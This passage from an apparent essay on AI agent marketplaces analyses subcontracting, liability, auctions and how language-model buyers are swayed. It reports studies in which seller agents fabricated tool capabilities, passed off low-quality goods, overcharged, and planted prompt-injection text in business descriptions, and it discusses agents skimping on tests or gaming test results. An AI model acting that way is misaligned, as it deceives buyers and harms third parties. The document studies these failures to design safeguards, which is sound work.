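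*COALESCE* tests a single decision within such a market, whether an agent should outsource a subtask. The agent compares the cost of doing the work itself with the full cost of hiring a contractor, which includes the contractor's price, the delay, the data transfer, the effort of fitting the result into the rest of the job, and the risk of relying on the contractor.

In 239 simulations, outsourcing reduced costs by an average of 41.8%. On 240 real tasks with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the saving was 20.3%. That saving fell to 1.9% without a rule that made the agent occasionally try an option at random.

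Comparing costs was apparently not enough to find good contractors, so the agent had to find them by trial. That is reasonable when a failed trial wastes a few cents, but much less attractive when the subtask involves medical records or a live payment system, where the buyer may not want an untried agent chosen by chance. The savings are also only in cost, so they don't show that honest bidding is profitable or that anyone would pay for a subcontractor's mistakes.

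### How failures add up

Subcontracting also makes it harder to predict whether a job will succeed. If a job has five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. With ten steps, the figure is about 60%. For a five-step job to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

To report its success probability honestly, a contractor has to combine the claims of all its subcontractors, and the errors in those claims compound. Each auction tends to select an agent that overestimates itself. Suppose a job depends on five subcontractors all succeeding, independently of one another. If each claims a 95% success rate but has a true rate of 90%, the contractor expects the job to succeed 77% of the time, when the true figure is 59%.

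Checking the work between steps makes the whole job much more likely to succeed. If the contractor catches every failure and has the step redone once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job 98.8%. If it catches only 80% of failures, the job succeeds 94% of the time. These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which won't be true if the instructions are wrong.

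Hidden subcontracting can also make a backup useless. Suppose a buyer hires two contractors to do the same job separately, and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But if both pass the job to the same agent, which also fails 10% of the time, and its failures affect both results, the buyer gets nothing 10% of the time. A buyer that pays for two independent attempts therefore needs to know who does the work.

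### Hidden effort and shared blame

A subcontractor can also save money by putting in less effort. A language-model agent might run fewer tests, reason more briefly or hand the work to a cheaper model, and the contractor may see only the result.

Suppose five subcontractors each do one step of a job worth $100. Each can spend $8 on tests to raise its step's chance of success from 70% to 95%. If the other four run their tests, the fifth agent's tests raise the job's chance of success from 57% to 77%, which is worth about $20. But if the five split the $100 equally when the job succeeds, the fifth agent gets only about $4 of that benefit, so it does better to skip the $8 tests.

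The tests would be worthwhile for each agent only if it earned about $40 more when the job succeeds than when it fails. The contractor can't pay all five agents a $40 bonus, because that would cost $200. It could instead pay fixed fees and fine each agent $40 after a failure. A careful agent would then pay the fine 23% of the time, although its own step fails only 5% of the time. Nearly four out of five of its fines would be for other agents' mistakes.

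Fines are much fairer when records show which step failed. A $32 fine on the agent responsible is then enough to make the tests worthwhile. A careful agent expects to pay $1.60 per job in fines, compared with about $9 when everyone is fined for every failure.

When a subcontracted task fails, it can be difficult to tell which agent is responsible. A contractor might leave out a requirement, the subcontractor might follow the incomplete instructions exactly, and a third agent might fail to notice the omission. Each could reasonably blame the others. Outcome-based payments don't solve this problem, because Porter and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies when one task has to wait for another.

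With resale, a researcher that sells notes containing a false figure has already been paid by the time anyone finds the error, and the writer that bought the notes loses the reward. The writer therefore has a strong reason to check the notes before buying them, but the researcher loses only if future buyers learn of the error and lower their bids.

The simplest rule for the buyer is to make the main contractor pay for any failure, whoever caused it. The buyer then needs to identify only one operator, and the contractor has a reason to choose and check its subcontractors carefully. The contractor can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

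This works only if the contractor can pay. A contractor that keeps $5 from each job would need twenty successful jobs to cover one $100 failure. The contractor must also remain liable after it identifies the subcontractor at fault. Otherwise an operator could register a second agent with no money, nominally subcontract the work to it, and let it take the blame.

### Proposals for long chains

The experiments with resale, subcontracting and outsourcing measured success, cost or earnings, but none tested a way to assign blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes ways to do so but reports no experiments. Tomašev and colleagues start from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which someone hired to do a job has different aims from the person who hired them and may hide information. They think most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, but they expect the problem to grow when agents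 work for different users, or for other agents whose aims nobody knows.

They warn that agents may pass on instructions without judging them, and trace this danger to a "zone of indifference", which for current agents generally includes any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. Suppose a buyer asks an agent to tidy a customer database. That agent tells a second one to remove inactive customers, and the second tells a third to delete every record that hasn't changed for a year. Each instruction looks acceptable to the agent that receives it, but the third agent deletes the records of customers who still have valid warranties.

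Tomašev and colleagues want agents to pause when a request is permitted but unclear in context, and to question it or ask a person. They note that agents may be reluctant to do this because language models tend to please whoever instructs them. A price auction would add to the reluctance, since an agent that stops to ask takes longer and may have to charge more. A platform would probably have to require such pauses or pay for them.

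Other proposals adjust the safeguards to the task. If a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, the buyer can safely use an untrusted agent. Open-ended research requires a trusted agent or expensive supervision. A task that needs little background information can go to a less trusted agent. If the task involves private data, each agent added to the chain exposes more of that data.

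For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an e-mail, making a trade or deleting a database, they call for tighter control from above and stricter "liability firebreaks", points where responsibility stops passing along the chain. In the database example, a firebreak at the first agent would make its operator answerable for the deletion, even though that agent never touched the records. The operator would then have good reason to forbid subcontractors from deleting data, or to require a backup first.

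## What if the buyer cannot check the work or is swayed by the wording of a bid?

Fines and outcome-based payments work only if the buyer finds out whether the work was good. A software repair can pass every test and still leave a security hole that nobody notices for months. When buyers cannot see such defects, price competition favors agents that save money by being careless.

Suppose a careful agent can do a job for $50 and leaves a harmful defect 5% of the time. A careless agent can do it for $35 but leaves a defect 20% of the time. Each defect does $200 of damage. Including the average damage, the job costs $50 + $10 = $60 with the careful agent and $35 + $40 = $75 with the careless one. But both agents honestly bid only their own costs, so the careless agent wins. In a second-price auction, the buyer pays it $50, the careful agent's bid, and then suffers an average of $40 in damage.

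### Low prices and low quality

In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) studied purchases in which only the suppliers know the quality of what they offer. They found that auctions are often inefficient in this situation, and that it is often best to make the suppliers take-it-or-leave-it offers one at a time until one accepts. They warned in a 1992 version of the paper that awarding the contract to the lowest bidder typically gets the buyer the lowest quality.

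Suppose each agent is equally likely to be quick or thorough, and the buyer can't tell which. A quick agent's work costs it $10 and is worth $20 to the buyer. A thorough agent's work costs $30 and is worth $80. In a second-price auction with two bidders, a thorough agent wins only if both are thorough, which happens a quarter of the time. The average total gain is 0.75 × $10 + 0.25 × $50 = $20. If the buyer instead offers $30 to one agent chosen at random, either type accepts, and the average gain is $30. The buyer's own share of the gain rises from $10 to $20. More bidders make the auction worse, since with ten, a thorough agent wins less than once in a thousand auctions.

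Changing the payment rule can't solve this by favoring thorough agents. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025), which uses a model based on Manelli and Vincent's, relies on the fact that a truthful rule can never give an agent with higher costs a better chance of winning. Any payment that made the extra chance worthwhile for a thorough agent would be even more profitable for a quick one, whose costs are lower, so the quick agent would claim to be thorough. The most the buyer can do is give both types the same chance, as the $30 offer does.

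Zhang proves that, for a broad class of purchases, the buyer's best mechanism is an auction that bans bids in certain ranges. The simplest version is a price floor. With a floor of $30, both types in the example bid $30 and the buyer chooses at random. When costs vary more widely, agents can still compete on price in ranges where those with lower costs don't do much worse work.

To choose these ranges, the buyer has to know how quality varies with cost across the market. This is hard to know for AI agents, because a cheap agent may be careless or may run on more efficient software. If it is just more efficient, a price floor wastes money.

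### Paying only for measurable work

Operators can also choose how careful their agents are. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why stronger rewards can reduce that care. When a job has several parts, paying for one part draws attention away from the others. Teachers paid by their students' test scores, for example, may spend less time teaching creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even when part of the output is easy to measure. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the rewards should be for other parts that compete with it for attention.

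Suppose a coding agent can spend its last $10 of computing on either passing the buyer's tests or looking for security holes. If the buyer pays only when the tests pass, the operator earns more if the agent works on the tests. A bigger reward for passing strengthens this incentive. The outcome-based payments of Porter and colleagues have the same weakness if the buyer treats passing the tests as success.

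A fixed fee removes the incentive to chase test results, but it works only if the agent does decent work without a bonus. A language model may do so because it was instructed to. But its operator still decides which model to run and for how long, and can keep any money saved.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured parts of a job to one worker and the rest to another. One agent could write the repair and be paid for each test the repair passes, while a second agent reviews the repair's security for a fixed fee. The second agent's operator would then have no test bonus to put ahead of the review.

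### Inspections, fines and deposits

Suppose an agent must pay $200 for every defect that somebody finds, and let *d* be the share of defects found. The careful agent now needs $50 + $10*d* to cover its costs, and the careless one needs $35 + $40*d*. The careful agent wins only if

50 + 10*d* < 35 + 40*d*,

which means that *d* must be more than one half. If inspectors find 40% of defects, the careless agent bids $51 and beats the careful agent's $54.

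Larger fines can make up for fewer inspections. Care costs an extra $15 per job and prevents 15 defects per 100 jobs, so the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed $100. A buyer that thoroughly inspects a random tenth of jobs would need a fine of more than $1,000. If each inspection cost $50, inspections would add an average of $5 per job, which is less than the $15 saved by hiring the careful agent.

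But even the careful agent would have to pay the $1,000 fine on one job in 200. A small operator might be unable to pay it, so the buyer would need to hold a deposit until defects had had time to appear. If the buyer returns the deposit after a month, it can't keep the money as a fine for a security hole discovered a year later. Random inspection of finished work appears to be untested with language-model bidders. The closest experiment audited the bidders' stated confidence.

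Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested deposits directly in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using a simulated market in which GPT-4o agents were both the buyers and the sellers. The platform fixed the prices, and sellers decided what quality to supply and what to advertise. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality.

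In one version of the market, only buyers' ratings discouraged cheating. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a falsely advertised item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A seller earns $6 from a falsely advertised sale, before any lost deposit, and $4 from an honest one. A seller that backs false claims with deposits therefore earns less than an honest one if buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of them ($6 − $8/4 = $4).

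Deposits cut the average number of falsely advertised sales per run from 45.8 to 14.0, although total sales rose from 357 to 462. Both buyers and sellers were better off. But when messages warned sellers of a price war, there were 8.0 falsely advertised sales with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

This is good evidence that deposits can discourage language models from lying about quality that buyers later see. It is weaker evidence about hidden defects, because buyers learned the true quality of everything they bought. Fixed prices also removed the competition that makes carelessness profitable in an auction.

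Making an agent responsible for solving the problem can leave it other ways to cheat. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports on simulated markets in which language-model experts diagnose a problem and buyers can't tell how serious it is. When experts had to solve the problem, every language-model buyer was willing to hire one. But the experts charged the higher price even for small problems, except when the researchers gave them a preference for equal outcomes. An agent that diagnoses a fault before bidding to repair it could exaggerate the job in the same way.

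### Harm to people outside the deal

If the $200 of damage falls on the buyer's customers, the buyer has little reason to look for defects. Even if it knows both agents' defect rates, it saves $15 by hiring the careless agent. If the buyer bears part of the damage, it prefers the careful agent only when its share is more than half, by the same arithmetic as for detection.

Bids don't include the harm an agent would do to others, so even a VCG auction that works as designed can choose the agent that does more harm overall.

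A platform could correct this by adding the expected damage to each bid before comparing them. The bids of $50 and $35 would become $60 and $75, and the careful agent would win. The platform would need to estimate each agent's defect rate, probably by inspecting its earlier work. It shouldn't leave those inspections to the buyer, because the buyer and the agent both benefit if harm to outsiders stays hidden. Injured customers can complain, but someone whose data has leaked may not know which company was responsible, let alone which agent.

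### When a language model chooses the winner

A buyer may let a language model read the bids and choose the winner. An agent can then win through its wording as well as its price. The proofs about honest bidding don't cover this case.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market to study such buyers. Customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents, received priced offers and paid. In the larger version, 100 customers chose among 300 Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing.

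When the search gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

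Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could attract customers by putting false claims in their descriptions. Some descriptions mentioned invented awards, claimed 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained text disguised as system instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The strongest version told agents to avoid the competitors because of an E. coli outbreak and an FBI investigation.

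| Buyer's model | False awards, popularity or warnings | Disguised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | almost no effect | almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | little effect | little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little effect | some effect from the strongest version |
| GPT-4o | more payments to the cheat | often all payments to the cheat |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | more payments to the cheat | often all payments to the cheat |

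A model that resisted manipulation could still be bad at comparing offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, always took the first offer in some tests. Every model favored the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the smallest bias was below that range. GPT-4.1 in the contractor market chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

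With buyers like these, a business gains more by answering faster than by improving its work. A task auction can remove the advantage of speed by setting a deadline and opening all the bids together. The buyer's model might still favor the bid at the top of the list, so the auctioneer should also shuffle the bids.

### Tests on newer models

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each buyer had to answer questions about Amazon products or Instagram accounts by choosing one of ten real data tools. All the tools cost the same, and the buyer saw only a short description of each. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer each question.

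The buyers chose a suitable tool for 87% to 89% of the Amazon questions when they saw the vendors' original descriptions. Tang and colleagues then gave each tool a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 further rounds. They prompted each agent only to get its tool chosen more often, and neither encouraged nor forbade lying.

All five seller models added claims that their tools could not meet. Four exaggerated only mildly, and buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence. Sellers also copied one another until their descriptions were nearly the same. Buyers then chose the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions across both platforms. Their success rate on Amazon fell to about 30%, compared with 28% for choosing at random.

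Unlike the buyers that obeyed disguised instructions, these buyers failed because ten descriptions made nearly the same claims, and even an excellent reader can't tell which of those are true. The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly once their prompts included a sentence asking them to claim no more than their tools returned. But each seller's operator writes the prompt and may prefer to leave that sentence out.

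Even when bids are honest, the choice can also depend on which model reads them. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels in New York. Five small or weak models chose the first option 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to what was offered but weighed price and quality very differently from one another. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. One extra point in a hotel's review score was worth about $107 to GPT-5.4 and $500 to the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. A buyer that switches models could therefore unintentionally change who wins its auctions.

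Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase one persuasive sentence could offset. They showed models two matched products, added a claim such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six versions of the wording won at least 95% of choices, but the price increases that cancelled their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or 80 cents to $10.70 on a $50 bid. Most of the models were older, and GPT-4o was the main reference, so the figures may not hold for buyers that use current models.

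### Structured bids and independent checks

A buyer can limit persuasion by accepting only structured bids, such as a form with a price, a delivery time and a success probability. A program can then score the bids by a fixed rule, so invented awards or disguised instructions cannot affect the result. Fradkin and Krishnan used this approach in their live market of six models.

A form can still contain false information. The inflated descriptions in *Toolflation* were largely lists of the data each tool supposedly returned, and sellers could have ticked the same items on a form. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms show a record of what each tool has actually returned next to its description. They did not test this with buyers, but it looks practical for tools that run on the platform and return results a program can check.

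An independent check before the buyer uses the work can prevent damage, whereas a fine only determines who pays for it afterwards. Checking can also change which agent the buyer should hire. Suppose a $5 check finds 80% of defects, and fixing each one costs $35. The average total cost is about $58 with the careful agent and $54 with the careless one, so the buyer should hire the careless agent and check its work. If the check finds only 40% of defects, the totals are about $62 and $67, and the careful agent is again the better choice.

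An AI checker may be less reliable than it seems. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewing agents were poor at telling good repairs from bad ones, so buyers should measure how many known defects a checker finds before relying on it.

### Human approval for irreversible actions

Liability gives an operator little reason to prevent a loss it cannot repay. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each job of permanently destroying data worth $1 million. The average damage is $1,000 per job. But if the operator has only $5,000, it can lose no more than that, so liability adds only $5 to its average cost per job.

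Human approval is worth paying for here. If reviewing each job takes $20 of a person's time and stops half of these mistakes, it prevents an average of $500 in damage. The same review would cost more than it saves on the careful agent's $50 job, where the average damage is only $10.

Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions but did not test how well this works. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents closed deals without checking with their owners. The owners later rated the weaker model's deals as highly as the stronger model's, so a person who sees only the final terms may well approve a bad deal. Someone approving a deletion, for example, needs to see which records the agent will delete and whether a working backup exists.
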